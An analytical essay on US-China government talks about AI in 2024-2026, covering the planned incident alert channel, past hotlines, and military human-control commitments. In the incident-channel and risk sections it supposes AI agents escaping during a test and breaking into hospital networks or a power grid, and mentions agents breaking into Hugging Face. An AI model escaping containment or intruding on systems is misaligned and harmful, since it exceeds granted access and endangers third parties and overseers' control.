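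President Biden and President Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Tarun Chhabra, who later spoke for Anthropic in the Senate, was one of the two leaders of the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation.

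The governments published separate statements, and neither repeated the other's complaint. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi went further at their next meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. The official Chinese summary also included the nuclear commitment, a rare case of the two governments' accounts agreeing on something specific.

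The commitment was easy to make, since no leader wants to hand a computer the power to start a nuclear war. It is also narrow. Under the Lima wording, AI could run a missile warning system and give a president false information, as long as the president made the final decision. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The American policy of 2022 is broader and requires a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

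### Beijing, May 2026

The talks resumed only in Trump's second year. During Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Its account did not mention a protocol or an American lead.

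Bessent may only have wanted to reassure Americans that talking was not a sign of weakness. But his reasoning, taken literally, would make Washington less willing to talk as China caught up, when an accident in a Chinese laboratory would become more dangerous.

The two governments also describe their wider relationship slightly differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls for "strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Chinese officials add "respect" before "fairness". In September, China's foreign ministry said that continuing the AI dialogue was part of building this relationship, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Beijing therefore seems to value the talks partly as recognition that China is an equal, whatever they achieve on safety.

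### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks that also covered AI. Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the officials kept chip controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

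Both governments announced the result at the end of Xi's visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ in small ways:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
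| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference is harmless as long as everyone remembers that the American term covers AI in general. An official who took the term literally might think that a runaway agent built on an ordinary model was too minor to report.

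The dialogue is for regular discussion. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test methods would be a first step towards a common standard.

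The incident channel is for emergencies. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and start breaking into Chinese hospital networks. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to the United States and have to decide whether it is a deliberate attack. The US government could use the channel to tell them that it was an accident, which model was involved, how to block it, and whether the company had shut it down.

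### What the governments have not settled

As Stan noted, the White House didn't define what counts as an incident. The American proposal at the New York talks covered incidents that threaten national security, but governments could easily disagree about which ones do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without doing much damage, so that case might not qualify. The theft of a dangerous model might, but a government would be reluctant to tell its rival about it. It is also unclear whether the channel covers near misses, which would provide the most useful lessons.

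The governments also haven't said who will staff the line or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The staffing matters because the talks have run through Bessent's Treasury and China's trade negotiators. Trade officials have a working relationship, but they aren't normally on call for cyberattacks. If the line stays within the trade talks, a tariff dispute could also cut it off.

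Companies would often know about an accident before the US government, so the channel needs domestic rules that make them report serious incidents quickly. The two governments also need to agree on how to respond to an alert, such as by confirming receipt within an hour, naming a technical contact and sending an update every few hours. Otherwise, the receiving government might wait for more information while the sender assumed the receiver was already blocking the attack.

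### Whether the November round took place

On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department but did not name it. On 17 November, EconoTimes still said the talks were due that month.

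Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither his account of the meeting nor Xinhua's mentions a session between officials. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of talks by early December. The round was probably delayed, unless the two governments count the leaders' conversation as the round.

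### Earlier hotlines

Berkowitz notes that some people have likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That line, which opened between Washington and Moscow in 1963, was a teleprinter. In 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship during their war with Egypt and its allies, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that the American planes taking off nearby were going to help the ship. Operators tested the line every hour, so both sides knew it worked.

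The American experience with China has been worse. The two presidents got a direct line in 1998. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton for a week. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing with authority to talk.

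The defence ministries set up their own phone line in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. China's defence ministry said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. China had also cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed them only after the two countries' leaders met in November 2023.

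These cases suggest two problems. Chinese officials may have no authority to speak until their leaders have decided on a position, which takes longest in a crisis. Beijing also sometimes treats communication as a reward for good behavior, whereas Washington wants it most when relations are bad. Chinese officials reply that a hotline can encourage risky American patrols near China, much as a seat belt might encourage someone to speed.

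The argument about patrols doesn't apply well to AI accidents, which either country can cause at home without sending anyone near the other's coast. China also has reason to want warnings because it fears the hacking abilities of American models. The incident channel may therefore work better than the older lines, but only if the people answering it can share technical facts without first asking top leaders. At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

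### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again at the APEC forum, three days after Washington released its rule on remote access to chips. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving three versions of the agreement:

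- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first would cover a single drone choosing a single target. The third would allow a general to order an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Bessent didn't say what makes an operation "major". The report says the agreement requires "other safeguards" but doesn't describe them.

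The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions, and Xi's remark doesn't necessarily refer to weapons. He had made the same general point in Washington in September, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xinhua also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

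Xinhua's silence doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, since summaries of such meetings leave a lot out. Xi may have agreed with a general remark that Bessent then made sound more definite, or the Chinese government may have accepted the idea without wanting to commit its armed forces publicly. But the government published the sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024, so it has been willing to make such a commitment public. For now, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker evidence of agreement than the Lima statement, although it would cover much more.

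### What human control of a weapon means in practice

Military writers usually distinguish three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the weapon can't attack until somebody approves the target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

Many armed forces have used the second arrangement for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor could not approve each shot in time. It defends one ship against objects that are easy to recognise, which limits the harm it can do by mistake.

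The Israeli Harpy drone, which China bought in the 1990s, is a harder case. Its crew chooses an area and launches the drone, which circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. A person decides to attack radars in that area, but the drone selects which one. Whether this counts as human control depends on how large the area is, how long the drone searches and how much the crew knows about who else is there.

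Approval by a person doesn't guarantee judgment either. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the plane as a hostile missile. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they trusted the computer. AI can make this worse by finding targets faster than people can check them. If five officers divide 300 targets among themselves and have ten minutes to approve them all, each officer has ten seconds per target.

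Meaningful control therefore requires that the operator have independent information about the target, enough time to use it, and a realistic chance of stopping the attack. Somebody also has to be responsible for the result. None of Bessent's three versions includes these conditions.

### American and Chinese positions on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and "appropriate" can mean little supervision for a missile defence system. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

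China has said since 2018 that it supports banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition is so narrow that few real weapons would meet it. A weapon must be lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn beyond what people expect. A drone with a working off switch would not qualify. A ban on use would also leave China free to develop fully autonomous weapons.

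Neither position would stop the other country from building the weapons it most wants. At international meetings, the two countries have taken a common position about as often as they have split:

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague, February 2023: call for responsible use | Supported | Supported |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
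| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024: "Blueprint for Action" | Supported | Didn't support |
| Biden–Xi statement, Lima, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026: declaration | Didn't sign | Didn't sign |

None of these texts was legally binding. The Seoul blueprint called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, but two months later agreed with Biden on the narrower sentence, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the wider wording or preferred to settle the matter directly with Washington.

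US policy on military AI shifted with the change of government. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries supported, though China did not. It also voted for the UN resolution that year. Under Trump it voted against the later resolution and declined to sign in A Coruña, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Rivalry with China existed throughout, so the administration's wider rejection of global governance probably explains more of the shift than the rivalry does.

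Governments have discussed possible binding rules in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so any major military power can block an agreement.

### Current military uses

Both armed forces are using AI more. The American system Maven analyses images and other data to find possible targets. A US military official said it had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people checked its suggestions. In 2023 the Pentagon also launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, with the stated aim of offsetting China's larger numbers. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline.

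China showed uncrewed combat aircraft and other robotic weapons at a parade in September 2025. Reuters reported that Norinco, a state arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI to provide combat support by itself. Because countries choose what to display at parades and product launches, these events reveal little about which systems work or how much freedom commanders give them.

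The war in Ukraine has given both the United States and China a strong reason to want more autonomy in weapons. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so manufacturers have added software that lets the drone follow a target on its own for the last part of its flight. Requiring a person to approve every attack up to the moment of impact would make such drones much less useful.

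In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it had no plans to use them for either purpose but insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. It then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Because the administration wouldn't accept these limits from an American supplier, it may not intend the Shenzhen understanding to restrict particular weapons.

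The relative gains discussed earlier help explain why the two governments could agree on nuclear decisions but not on drones. Keeping a president in charge of nuclear weapons has almost no disadvantage for either country, and each would do it even if the other cheated. Requiring a person to approve each drone attack slows a military in battle, so a side that ignores the rule gains an advantage. Inspectors also couldn't easily catch a violation, because a software update can remove the approval step without changing how the drone looks.

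### Do the talks make a difference?

The best argument for the talks is that they could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how this might work. Suppose Chinese officials find AI agents from the United States inside their power grid and think there is a 20% chance that Washington sent them deliberately. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents and a false warning to disguise 30% of its attacks.

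| What happens | Chance that the attack is deliberate |
|---|---|
| Before either government says anything | 20% |
| Washington sends a warning | 8% |
| Washington stays silent | 64% |

A warning is reassuring only because Washington is less likely to send one after a real attack. If it sent false warnings after 90% of its attacks too, the estimate would stay at 20%. Silence also becomes more alarming once both sides expect warnings. Beijing might take a delay as a sign of guilt even if the only reason for it is that a company hasn't yet told its government what happened.

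If Washington sent warnings after only 10% of accidents and never sent a false one, silence would raise the estimate only slightly, to about 22%. A line that nobody uses is therefore nearly worthless, though not very dangerous. This supports the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. They could start with test messages, like the hourly tests between Washington and Moscow, and reports of minor incidents.

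Sceptics point out that the talks have changed little. The United States tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting, and nothing the two governments have announced would slow a company in either country. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators suggested before the September summit that Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more American restrictions, and the new chip rule proved them right. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

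The sceptics are right about the race, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the incident channel, which is meant to contain accidents. Washington and Moscow kept building missiles after they set up their hotline in 1963, but it was still worth having in 1967. The criticism applies more strongly to the wider dialogue, because comparing safety tests is useful only if it changes what companies do, and there is no evidence yet that it has. Talks could also do some harm if politicians cited them as proof that they had dealt with the danger.

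Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are among the issues still unsettled, according to AsiaOne, so AI may get little attention. A joint text would be much better evidence of progress than another promise to talk if it named the offices that will answer the incident line, or repeated Bessent's account of military decisions in both Chinese and English.
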